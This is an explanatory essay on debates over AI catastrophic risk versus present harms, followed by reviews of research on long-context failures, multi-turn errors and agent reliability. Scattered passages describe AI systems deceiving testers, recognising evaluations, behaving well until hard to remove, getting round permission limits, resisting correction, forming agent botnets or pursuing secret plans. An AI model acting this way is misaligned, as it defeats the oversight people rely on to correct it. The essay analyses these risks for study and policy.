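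The forecasts also have different dates because they refer to different events. Amodei worried in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought this could cost hundreds of billions of dollars, a disaster but far short of extinction. Coxon told the news agency AFP that highly dangerous systems could exist by the end of 2027, as reported in The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Hubinger's estimate covers a decade, and Yudkowsky and Soares decline to give a date.

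They disagree even more about remedies. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international agreement that stops anyone from building superintelligence. Coxon suggested a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, and by November he was asking Anthropic to refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement at all. Bengio is working on a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict but not act. Hinton has proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts, so that it would care about people even after they could no longer control it.

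Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He proposes "pacing" instead. Outside evaluators would work within each company with the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits on the speed of progress, and governments would seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states. His November essay added proposals for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

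These remedies differ because their supporters disagree about how difficult alignment is. Amodei thinks that careful training, better ways to look inside models and a willingness to hold a model back can manage the problem. In the post, thezvi describes this as a belief that well-run companies and moderate caution will be enough, and calls even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Slower development may be sufficient if alignment is mainly a matter of care, but if nobody knows how to achieve it, delay only postpones the disaster unless researchers use the time to find out.

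### The charge that the warnings are advertising

Many of these warnings come from people whose companies profit when AI looks powerful. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that a warning can be sincere and still work as advertising. Companies that need enormous investment have to persuade people that their technology is very powerful, and he suggests that a machine described as able to end civilisation will also seem able to handle everyday office tasks such as email.

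The writer Richard Seymour is harsher in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He thinks insiders who talk of extinction are really claiming that their own work is supremely important and deserves unprecedented investment. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence told Peck that if AI is so dangerous that companies and governments need AI to defend themselves, their spending on it stops being optional. He added that all the attention is "what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow", the tour on which a company courts investors before it first sells shares to the public.

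Big Technology replies that the warnings are terrible marketing, because they encourage politicians to demand pauses just when AI companies need to grow. It expected that they might hurt the companies' plans to sell shares. Anthropic still raised $81 billion in November, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in the largest initial share sale on record. This weakens the claim that the warnings were bound to hurt the companies, though it doesn't show that they helped.

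Coxon's finances are a better reply, though an imperfect one. He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested, and told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher company valuation. But he still held shares in OpenAI. At Stanford in November he called them "blood money" and defended keeping them, then promised a few days later to donate their full value to AI safety organisations. Big Technology also points out that speaking out can lead to book deals and jobs.

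The charge has much less force against people outside the companies. Yudkowsky and Soares want to stop the work that the companies are selling, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. A speaker's motives matter most when other people have to take his word for something. Amodei's claim that progress has become drastically faster rests partly on what he sees inside Anthropic, so outsiders have good reason to want it checked. Anyone can examine Russell's coffee robot argument for themselves, no matter who repeats it.

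Self-interest may distort which remedy people choose more than how they describe the danger. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, concludes that nobody should halt AI development and that Anthropic can do more good if it is among the leaders. He may be right, but that conclusion is unusually convenient for someone in his position.

### Why not just unplug it?

AI systems run on electricity and on chips in data centers, all of which people supply and repair. A system that killed those people would soon shut down too. So it seems that people could cut the power at the first sign of trouble, and that a clever machine would avoid destroying what it depends on.

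One answer is that software already acts on the physical world. According to Infobae, Coxon pointed out on CNN that people can connect ChatGPT to the lights in their homes. Someone could also connect a more capable system to laboratory robots or let it send emails. With email, it could get people to do physical tasks for it by hiring or deceiving them.

Cutting the power also requires somebody to notice the problem in time, find the right machines and accept the consequences of turning them off. A system that behaved well until it was hard to remove would give its operators no early reason to act, and by then hospitals and banks might depend on it. The botnet that Amodei fears could not be switched off in one place, because its parts would run on other people's computers around the world. But the largest AI models need specialised chips, so most hijacked computers could not run a full copy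 of one. The authorities might still be able to find and shut down the data centres that could.

A system also does not have to survive a catastrophe to cause one. If it helped to create and release a pathogen, people would keep dying after its power failed. A system with badly chosen aims might not plan for its own upkeep, just as the boat in the video game CoastRunners kept collecting points while it was on fire.

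AI's physical dependence on people is a stronger objection to the idea of a lasting takeover. Coxon's examples show how software could start to affect the world, but not how it could manage without people. For that, machines would have to mine materials, make chips, generate power and repair one another. Companies might eventually build such machines because they are profitable, and an AI system could wait for them. Building them would take much longer than learning to hack, so a forecast of dangerous hacking within a year does not imply a takeover in that time.

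## The view that the two need not be ranked

Some people think it is unnecessary to choose between addressing present harm and preventing catastrophe. Baum (2016) wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that people could act against both at once. In *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, the law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024) wrote that regulators should focus on both.

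People who hold this view often run together three arguments:

- Safety means preventing harm of any size, so no sharp line divides the two fields.
- Present failures can add up to a catastrophe or set one off.
- The same measures reduce both risks.

The claims behind this view can each be true without the others. Someone who doubts that today's failures could grow into a catastrophe might still support outside audits of AI companies, because audits help with both risks.

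### Whether AI safety is one field

In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a research project as AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on biased software or the loss of privacy just as much as work on loss of control. Many researchers use the term more narrowly, for work on catastrophic risks from future systems.

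Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which definition of "safety" would be most useful. They point out that most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and that its methods rarely depend on the size of the harm. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such material. They also object that the narrow definition is a form of gatekeeping. Under it, two teams could run similar experiments, but only the team that claimed to have learned something about future systems would be doing "safety" research.

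The two fields are separate in practice. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, the field that studies present harms such as bias. Specialists in most subjects work mainly with one another, so this figure does not show that the separation is harmful. Harding and Kirk-Giannini think the separation is harmful, and want the two groups to publish in the same places and AI companies to stop running separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.

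A shared definition does not settle what to do first. Sprained ankles and heart attacks are both medical problems, but a hospital treats the heart attack first. Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept this and would rank projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. They suspect that work on catastrophic risk would not rank higher, but they do not make the comparison. They also argue that a field organised this way would reduce harm most effectively, which is close to true by definition. Estimating each project's benefit is hard, because present harms have a long record and catastrophic ones have none. Their argument gives automatic priority to neither.

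### How smaller harms could add up

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes the causal argument in most detail in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). The usual picture of an AI catastrophe is what she calls *decisive*, in which a superintelligent system causes an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently cripples civilisation. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, many smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which each emission of greenhouse gas seems minor but the total may do irreversible damage.

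The process she describes has four stages. It starts with a local disturbance, such as a bug in one AI model. The disturbance spreads through connections between systems, much as the failure of one power station can overload others. Its effects then grow, for instance when a second AI system treats the first one's errors as facts and builds on them. Eventually, society reaches a threshold at which even a small shock can cause drastic change.

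Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a story set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, governments watch their citizens constantly, and fake media has made rational public debate almost impossible. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people who no longer trust what they read or hear resist efforts to restore order, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

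One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 became a global emergency. The pandemic did show how fast a shock can spread, but the world economy recovered, and her argument requires a permanent collapse. Her scenario is also a thought experiment, so it cannot be used to estimate how likely such a collapse is. Its early stages are easier to observe than the plans of a future superintelligence, but nobody has observed the whole path, so this risk is also speculative.

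Very little of the harm in her story comes from AI that misreads a situation. Surveillance and manipulation do the most damage when the technology works well. Ordinary AI errors matter mainly near the end, when the crisis makes them worse. The story therefore gives people who work on present harms a reason to care about catastrophe, but it gives much less support to the claim that a catastrophe would begin with unreliable AI.

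Smaller harms could also make a catastrophe worse without making it more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) divides the total risk into two parts. If C is a catastrophe involving AI and E is a permanent disaster such as extinction or the lasting loss of human agency, its formula amounts to:

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C)

Suppose that the chance of the catastrophe is 2%, and that the chance of never recovering from it is 10%. The first part of the total is then 0.2%. If hospitals and governments come to depend so heavily on AI that they can't function without it, the chance of never recovering might double to 20%. The first part would then double to 0.4%, even though the catastrophe was no more likely. These figures are invented, and the formula only combines estimates, but it explains why someone worried about extinction might care whether a hospital can still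 work with its software switched off.

Some gradual harms may never produce an incident to report. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, imagine someone who repeatedly asks an assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply is sympathetic, and a tester who checked the replies one at a time would find nothing wrong. But over many sessions the assistant learns which explanations the user likes and makes other views harder to consider. Li and colleagues do not claim that this happens in every system, and they note that studies of AI companions found short-term reductions in loneliness. They want researchers to follow users over time, and they decline to rank such harms above existential threats.

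### Catastrophe through incompetence

Mark Bishop, an AI expert on the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, describes a much faster route to catastrophe. His *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* replies to Stephen Hawking's warning that machines might surpass people. Bishop believes computers will never have genuine understanding or consciousness, but he thinks they could still threaten humanity because badly designed autonomous weapons could rapidly escalate a conflict when they face each other.

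Suppose two countries let armed drones patrol a disputed border and return fire without human approval. One drone mistakes a flare for a missile and shoots. A drone on the other side correctly detects an attack and shoots back, and more drones join in. Neither country wanted a battle, and each machine followed its rules, but commanders on both sides may learn of the fight only after people have died. For this to become a global catastrophe, the fighting would have to spread to much more destructive weapons, and people might still stop it before then.

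Bishop's point about weapons does not depend on his views about machine minds. A system that understood language perfectly could still mistake a flare for a missile. The mistake is so dangerous because the machine has the authority to use force and acts too quickly for anyone to overrule it. Alan Bundy feared an automated missile defence for the same reasons. People who worry mainly about incompetent machines therefore have their own reason to take catastrophe seriously.

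### Measures that reduce both risks

Baum proposed three steps that he thought would help with both near-term and long-term AI. Researchers would put more weight on what AI does for society and less on capability for its own sake. They would also study how to prevent harmful side effects, and governments would build closer links with computer scientists to make better policy.

His examples of side effects are a drone that kills civilians as well as terrorists and a superintelligent stock-trading system that attacks people. These may be less alike than they seem, because the drone might need to get better at recognising civilians, while the trading system could recognise people and still attack them.

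The two groups can also learn from each other. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that people worried about the long term should follow work on present problems, because today's policies and research directions could affect what happens much later. People who work on present problems could in turn benefit from the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

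Tokson and colleagues make a similar argument about law. Once a legislature has passed rules for today's AI, it can amend them to deal with new threats instead of starting from nothing. Fear of catastrophe may also win support for these rules from people who don't normally worry about discrimination or privacy. One of their examples is red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Testers can use the same exercise to find toxic answers and to learn how much dangerous information the model contains.

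The overlap varies from one measure to another:

| Measure | For a system that misreads context | For a system that pursues unintended aims |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Testers can leave needs unstated and count how often the system misses them | Testers can look for deception or attempts to get round controls |
| Incident reporting | Other users learn which situations cause errors | Researchers see early examples while the damage is small |
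| Limits on an agent's permissions | A mistake can affect only the files and tools the agent can reach | The agent has fewer ways to gain resources or resist correction |
| Outside audit | Auditors can check that a product works for the people who rely on it | Auditors can check a company's claims about models it has not released |
| Liability | A company that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them | A company has a reason to keep a dangerous system contained |

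Limits on permissions may be the best measure against both risks, because they can help even when nobody knows why a system might misbehave. An assistant that can't send email can't send the wrong one, whether through a misunderstanding or on purpose. However, a very capable agent might find a way around the limit, which a merely confused one is less likely to look for.

The other measures also tend to work less well against unintended aims. Harding and Kirk-Giannini note that many researchers doubt whether watching a model's behaviour gives enough assurance about more agentic systems, partly because such systems might deceive their testers. These researchers also want to examine the model's internal computations. Incident reports are useful only if people survive the incident and can still correct the system.

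Liability has a different limit, because a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets. Insurance can help with car crashes, which usually harm a few people at a time, but it could not compensate everyone if a disaster struck them all at once.

Some measures address one problem and do little for the other. A rule that medical chatbots must reach a certain accuracy would protect patients from bad advice, but developers could meet the standard without learning anything about the aims of a more capable system. A proposed halt on training any model that needs more than a set amount of computing power might delay dangerous systems, but it would leave existing chatbots in use with their present faults.

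The same measure can reduce one risk and increase the other. An assistant that gets better at working out what people mean but do not say will make fewer foolish mistakes. That skill might also help a system with unintended aims to recognise when it is being tested or to deceive the person supervising it.

### What still has to be ranked

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, point out that businesses routinely deal with very different risks at once. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while preparing for the day its carbon-intensive business is no longer viable. They suggest charting each AI risk by likelihood and impact, and responding in proportion to its level. In their tentative chart, human extinction through runaway AI has a low likelihood and a very high impact, while bias is extremely likely but has less impact overall.

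A chart like this makes disagreements easier to see, but it is also a tool for ranking risks. Anyone who wants a proportionate response has to decide how much unlikely extinction matters compared with almost certain bias. Sætra and Danaher acknowledge that the dispute becomes harder if attention is scarce, and that people might recognize extinction risk but decide to tolerate it for now.

When work on the two risks overlaps, less time may have to be divided between them. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 hours to test whether a new agent misreads requests and whether it hides what it is doing. Both sets of tests require access to the agent and a realistic simulated office, which take 400 hours to arrange. The regulator still has to divide the other 600 hours between the two sets. If the preparation could not be shared, the regulator would have to do the preparation twice, leaving 200 hours for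 testing, or give up one set of tests.

Kasirzadeh's own proposals would also compete for resources. For decisive risks, she wants centralised controls on advanced AI, similar to those that limit the spread of nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she wants a network of bodies that monitor different parts of society and share what they find. She would combine the two in a single framework, but governments would still have to pay for both.

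The two kinds of work may compete less if they draw on different people and money. In *Is There a Trade-off Between Immediate and Longer-term AI Safety Efforts?* (2018), Krakovna described the funding as "two growing pies that don't overlap very much". She argued that many donors to research on advanced AI would not have paid for work on present problems, and that the field was too small to take many researchers from elsewhere. She thought media attention was a bigger problem and would have been happy for journalists to stop writing about superintelligence.

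Her argument works less well for lawmakers, who have limited time in each session, and it may not apply to a field that has since grown. Häggström (2024) points out in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that concern about one risk might also increase the total attention that AI receives. Researchers had begun to test this possibility in two preliminary studies by the time he wrote.

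Some critics object to the alliance itself. Krakovna called people who care about current and future AI systems "natural allies", but Sætra and Danaher quote the linguist Emily Bender as saying that those who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of people working on present harms. She accuses the first group of using distraction tactics and ignoring the earlier work of AI's critics. Sætra and Danaher doubt that people who hold this view would meet to agree on a risk chart.

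They see a slim chance of a narrower deal, which Stix and Maas proposed in *Bridging the gap*. It would be what lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people support the same policy for different reasons and leave their deeper dispute unresolved. For instance, both groups could support audits of algorithms or a ban on some military uses of AI. But if they won a law requiring audits, they would still have to decide whether auditors should start with hospital software or with unreleased models at AI companies.

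## How well current systems use context

People who prioritize the risks of current AI systems have to show that these systems fail too often for how much people trust them. A common explanation for the failures is that AI misreads context. Since 2023, researchers have tested this by hiding facts in long documents, giving instructions a piece at a time, and asking questions that depend on something too obvious to mention. The leading models have become very good at finding a stated fact in a long text, but they are much less dependable when they have to follow a long series of changes or notice the unstated assumptions in a request.

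### How a model draws on earlier text

Almost all large language models use *attention*, a calculation that determines how much each earlier token affects the processing of the current one. When a tenant asks a chatbot how much notice her lease requires, a correct answer depends on the lease's sixty-day notice clause having enough influence on the reply.

For every token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. Roughly speaking, the query represents what information would be useful at this point, the key represents what a token has to offer, and the value is the information it passes on. The model compares the current query with each available key by multiplying the corresponding numbers and adding up the results. This gives token *i* a match score, *s*<sub>i</sub>, which the model converts into a weight:

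weight of token *i* = exp(*s*<sub>i</sub>) / [exp(*s*<sub>1</sub>) + … + exp(*s*<sub>n</sub>)]

It then mixes the values in proportion to their weights. A large model does this many times in parallel in each of dozens of layers, so later layers can combine what earlier ones gathered.

Attention weights always add up to 1, so irrelevant text takes a share. Suppose one useful token has a match score of 8 and every other token has a score of 0. The useful token gets about 75% of the weight among 1,000 other tokens, but about 3% among 100,000. This example shows how a fact can be inside the context window and still have little effect on the answer. It does not predict how any real model will perform, because real models can learn to separate useful tokens from useless ones more sharply than this.

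Training on long inputs also takes a lot of computation, because doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons the model makes. Developers have therefore often trained models mostly on short texts, then adapted them to longer ones. This adaptation can reduce performance. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) compared long-window and short-window versions of two families of open models, Phi-3 and OLMo 3, and found that the long-window version did significantly worse in 20 of 23 comparisons.

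### Facts hidden in long documents

The experiment that made this problem well known is now mainly of historical interest. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) tested models on 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, giving them 10, 20 or 30 Wikipedia passages with each question. One passage contained the answer, and the others were on related subjects. The researchers varied the position of the passage with the answer and checked whether the model's reply contained a correct answer.

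Models did best when the useful passage came at the beginning or end. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, answered 56.1% of the questions correctly from memory and 88.3% when it received only the right passage. With 20 or 30 passages and the right one in the middle, it could score lower than it did from memory. Models with longer context windows performed almost identically to their shorter-window versions on texts that fit in both.

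Many later tests hid a single odd sentence, the "needle", in a long irrelevant text, the "haystack". A model can often pass such a test by matching words, for example when the question mentions Dresden and only one sentence in the text does too. In *NOLIMA*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) removed such matches. One of their hidden sentences says that a character called Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to connect the opera house with Dresden.

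The score is the share of questions for which the model names the right character. GPT-4o fell from 99.3% on short texts to 69.7% at 32,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novella, and most of the other models lost more than half their short-text score. Accuracy fell further when the researchers added an irrelevant sentence that did share words with the question. Both results fit how attention works, since an indirect association tends to produce a weaker match than a repeated word, so other text can more easily outweigh it.

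Small models still have this problem. In *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026), the small open model Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 36.7% to 17.2% on the same test as the text grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On a more conventional question-answering test, it dropped only from 86.4% to 77.0%. Changing how the model represents word positions based on the question raised its 32,000-token score on the harder test to 29.1%, which is still poor.

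*General Decision Models* (2026) tested two larger and much newer models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3, on texts of only 4,000 to 16,000 tokens. Their accuracy also fell as the texts grew longer, and they made the least use of evidence near the middle.

Questions about longer documents may be harder for reasons other than length, so a fair test of length has to keep the question and the evidence the same. *Context-Length Robustness in Question Answering Models* (2026) does this by adding only irrelevant text. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) reports that length lowers performance even when a model retrieves all the information it needs. Finding a clause in a lease and reasoning correctly about it are therefore separate skills, and extra text can interfere with either.

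### What the tests of 2026 found

Newer tests ask for more than one hidden fact:

| Test | What the long text contains | How a model earns credit |
|---|---|---|
| MRCR | Eight related items at chosen positions | Giving exactly the item the question refers to |
| Oolong | Many small facts scattered throughout | Combining them correctly, with partial credit for a number that is nearly right |
| GraphWalks | A list of links between points | Naming the right points, such as those a set number of steps away |
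| Cup swapping | A long series of swaps between cups on 100 tables | Saying where three balls on one table end up |
| Code tracking | Computer files followed by a long series of edits | Reproducing a few lines of the final version exactly |

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ATLAS*, combined the first three tests with six others and ran them on 26 models, mostly at lengths from 8,000 to a million tokens. The models' overall scores were on average 24.3% lower for lengths up to a million tokens than for lengths up to 128,000. Claude Opus 4.6's score was only 8.5% lower, while the worst model's was 60.5% lower.

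When a text was too long for a model's context window, the testing software cut out the middle, so the 24.3% average mixes models that used the text badly with models that never received all of it. Either problem would hurt a user with a long document, but only the first is a failure to use context.

The losses also depended heavily on the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview averaged 85.0 on MRCR for lengths up to 128,000 tokens and 49.7 for lengths up to a million. The second figure includes the shorter texts, so the model's average on the longer ones must have been about 45. But it scored 98.3 over the full range of lengths on a test of learning to sort items into categories from examples. A company that chose the model because of that result could be badly disappointed when using it to find one contract among thousands.

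The last two tests in the table come from *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, October 2026). *LEAPS* distinguishes recall, where the answer is in the text, from *state tracking*, where the model has to work out the result of many changes. It also tests whether a model can learn a pattern from many observations, such as predicting a chess player's next move from that player's past games. It covers 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8.

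The leading commercial models had nearly perfect recall even at 512,000 tokens. But on cup swapping and two similar tasks, they often did no better than a naive strategy such as guessing at random or assuming that nothing had changed. Each swap is trivial, but missing one can make the final answer wrong. Across the new tasks, some models' scores fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. Performance on pattern learning also tended to fall eventually, even though more examples should make a pattern easier to learn.

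One open model, GPT-OSS-120B, misused its context when predicting a market movement from a long list of past cases. In two of the cases, the answer matched the last number in the data. The model treated this as the rule, ignored the rest and got the answer wrong. Gary Smith used random spending records to illustrate his worry about programs that mistake flukes for patterns, and that worry applies quite directly here.

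Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code for state tracking and limited how much they could write before answering. Some models ran out of space while listing every swap. An agent that could write a short program would solve the cup puzzle easily, so this result is weak evidence about agents whose work can be turned into a program. It is more worrying for work that can't, such as following who has agreed to what over months of emails.

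### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People rarely explain everything they want in their first message. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested what happens when users explain it gradually. They split 600 complete instructions into pieces, covering tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving arithmetic problems. A second language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message.

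In one of the problems, a boy called Jay wants to make 60 snowballs. He can make 20 an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. Since 8 melt each hour, he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. In the split version, the first message asks only how long until Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages give his speed, his target and finally the melting rate. A model that answers before the last message will probably give three hours.

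All 15 models did worse when the instructions came in pieces, by 39% on average, even though a model could try several times and the conversation ended as soon as it gave a correct answer. When the researchers put the pieces into a single message as a bulleted list, scores averaged 95.1% of those for the original instructions, which rules out the rewording as the main cause.

Laban and colleagues ran every test ten times to find out whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They measured ability by a score near the top of the ten runs, and unreliability by the gap between that score and one near the bottom. Ability fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction differed by about 50 points. Most of the decline therefore came from inconsistency. The models could often do the task, but a user couldn't tell in advance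 whether a particular run would go well.

Early mistakes persist because a model's own replies stay in the context window and become part of the text from which it produces the next reply. Laban and colleagues found that models often attempted a full solution too soon, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied on the faulty attempt even after receiving the missing facts. The models also gave too little weight to messages in the middle of the conversation. Two models that reason at length before answering did no better. Their replies were longer, and longer replies tended to contain more assumptions.

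Repeating the user's words helped only partly. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o averaged 93.0 when it received complete instructions and 59.1 when it received them in pieces. When each message repeated everything the user had said so far, its score rose to 65.3. A full recap at the end raised it to 76.6, but software can't easily add one because there is no way to tell in advance which message will be the last. Making token selection less random did not solve the problem either.

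The conversations were simulated, and Laban and colleagues thought real ones might go worse, because their simulated user stayed on topic and always supplied enough information in the end. But a real person might notice a wrong assumption and object to it. The newest systems in the study, such as Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from the first half of 2025, so the 39% figure is not a reliable estimate for the models of late 2026.

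### Walking to the car wash

In early 2026, a user of the social network Mastodon told four chatbots that his car needed washing and that the nearest car wash was 50 metres away, then asked whether to walk or drive. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), ChatGPT, Claude, Mistral and Perplexity all told him to walk. The correct answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash, an unstated requirement that people take for granted.

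*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) reproduces similar answers from Gemini and DeepSeek and attributes the mistake to "salience bias". The short distance is the most prominent detail and would decide most questions about walking or driving, but the purpose of this trip makes it irrelevant.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) tested this explanation by making seven models choose immediately between "walk" and "drive" and comparing the probabilities each gave to the two words. Six models gave "walk" the higher probability in all six wordings of the question, with average odds in its favor ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Across this and two similar scenarios, those six models got only 9 of 108 answers right.

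The experiment then changed parts of the question. Hiding or contradicting the distance made every model more likely to choose "drive", but changing the purpose of the trip had smaller and less consistent effects. A system that fully understood the problem would choose "drive" at any distance, yet all seven models' preferences varied with distance in much the same way as they did for a trip to a coffee shop. The purpose should have decided the answer, but it was only one of several factors that influenced the models' choices.

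The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, chose correctly in 16 of 18 cases. The same model mistook a coincidence for a rule in the market test, so success with one kind of context does not guarantee success with another. The experiment did not let the models reason before answering, and some might have noticed the problem if it had. But a newer model's correct answer may be less impressive than it looks, because thousands of people discussed the puzzle online and the solution could be in its training data.

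Models can also invent answers when the documents they are given lack the information. If a manager asks about a subsidiary that none of the supplied reports mentions, the assistant should say that the reports do not cover it. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) included questions about things absent from the documents and counted how often models invented an answer. Most models did so more often as the documents grew. GLM 4.5 Air's rate rose from 3.4% at 32,000 tokens to 12.4% at 128,000, and Llama 3.3 70B's rose from 41.7% to 53.9%. Overall accuracy fell in all 26 models tested at both lengths, by a median of 10.4 percentage points.

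At 32,000 tokens, one of those two models invented an answer about twelve times as often as the other. This gap matters for the wider dispute because it suggests that inventing answers is not simply inherent to language models. A hospital or bank could therefore remove much of this risk by choosing its model carefully, though it would still have to test the model on documents as long as those it uses.

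### When the software is to blame

Many people who build AI products would object that a model can fail these tests because of somebody else's mistake. If a user leaves out a requirement, or a company's software never passes on the relevant file, even a model that read its context perfectly would fail. Laban and colleagues' results partly support this, because the same models did well when they received the whole instruction at once. But a person who is still working out what she wants can't write a complete instruction, and a good human assistant would ask her questions before starting.

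Results on the car wash puzzle support the objection. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the puzzle with a short set of instructions, called STAR, for working through a problem in order. The model correctly recommended driving in all 100 trials of a final check. When the same instructions were part of long prompts like those companies write for real products, it answered correctly in 0 of 20 trials with one prompt and 6 of 20 with another.

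So the same model could look sensible or foolish depending on text that the user would normally never see. In five of the 20 trials with the second long prompt, the reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash but did not count as a recommendation to drive. Software scored the replies by searching for set phrases and may have misread a few, but a few errors would not explain the difference between 100% and 0%.

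The company that wrote the long prompt may well be at fault, and better engineering may well fix the problem, but that does not help people using the product, who get the combination of model and prompt that the company chose. A regulator that approved the model alone would have learned little about the product, which is a good reason to test the complete system as people will use it. Sensitivity to the wording of instructions raises the same problem.

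The strongest evidence on the other side comes from practical work. During 2026, agents became much better at long software tasks and at puzzles designed to be unlike their training data. An agent could hardly finish hours of work if it constantly lost track of what it had done, so poor scores on the cup test must exaggerate the problem for some jobs. Agents can make up for weak use of context by writing themselves notes, searching their files and running tests on their code. These aids work best when mistakes show up quickly, as when a program crashes, and less well when nobody notices an error until much later.

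### From a wrong answer to a dangerous one

None of these tests measures harm. Someone who follows bad advice about a car wash loses a few minutes, but the same kind of mistake about a patient's medicines could matter far more. Estimating the harm would also require knowing how often people ask such questions, whether they act on the answers and what happens when they do. A model with a higher error rate could cause less harm if its users checked its work.

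The results are more directly relevant to agents. Suppose a woman tells an agent in the morning to tidy her company's customer records but not to delete any. By the afternoon, her instruction may be a small part of a context window that holds thousands of commands and results. If the instruction has too little influence, the agent might delete records even though it has no aim that conflicts with hers. But another agent might recall the instruction perfectly and delete them anyway. A recall test can show whether the first explanation is plausible for a particular model, but it cannot rule out the second.

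A system that tracks state poorly would struggle to carry out a long secret plan, which might also reassure people who fear loss of control. But it would struggle with long legitimate tasks for the same reason, so companies have a strong incentive to fix the problem. The notes and programs that help an agent keep track of a company's accounts could help it keep track of a secret plan too.

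## Whether reliability improves as capability grows

The evidence only partly supports the idea that AI systems become more dependable as they become more capable, which people who expect today's failures to fade often assume. Newer agents break fewer rules, estimate their chances of success more accurately and finish much longer tasks. But when researchers gave the same agent the same task several times, newer agents were hardly more likely than older ones to get the same result each time.

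### Running each task five times

A typical benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing models, shows how often a model succeeds in a single run. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured what such a score leaves out. Kapoor and another member of the Princeton group, Arvind Narayanan, had already taken a side in the wider dispute when they wrote *AI as Normal Technology*. The group tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The newest included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

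The agents worked on two sets of tasks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant that browses the web and handles files. In τ-bench, the agent acts as an airline customer service clerk who can change bookings and issue refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. The researchers also tried five rewordings of each task, gave tools a 20% chance of failing, and changed details such as date formats. After finishing a task, the agent rated its own confidence. A language model then searched the records for rule violations, such as refunding the wrong amount.

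This gave twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What the measures compare or count | Result for newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost across repeated runs | Outcomes still vary, with no dependable improvement |
| Robustness | Success with failing tools, changed formats and reworded requests | Near the maximum for tools and formats, modest gains for rewording |
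| Predictability | Whether confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and a score that combines the two | Confidence matches success better, but separates successes from failures better only on τ-bench |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the violations are | Markedly fewer violations, most of them low or moderate in severity |

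The overall score, an average of the first three groups, rose only slightly over 24 months of model releases. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the average because a good average can hide a rare disaster.

### Two agents that are both 80% accurate

To measure whether outcomes repeat, the researchers calculated *p*, the share of runs in which the agent succeeded, for each task. The score is then:

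outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)²

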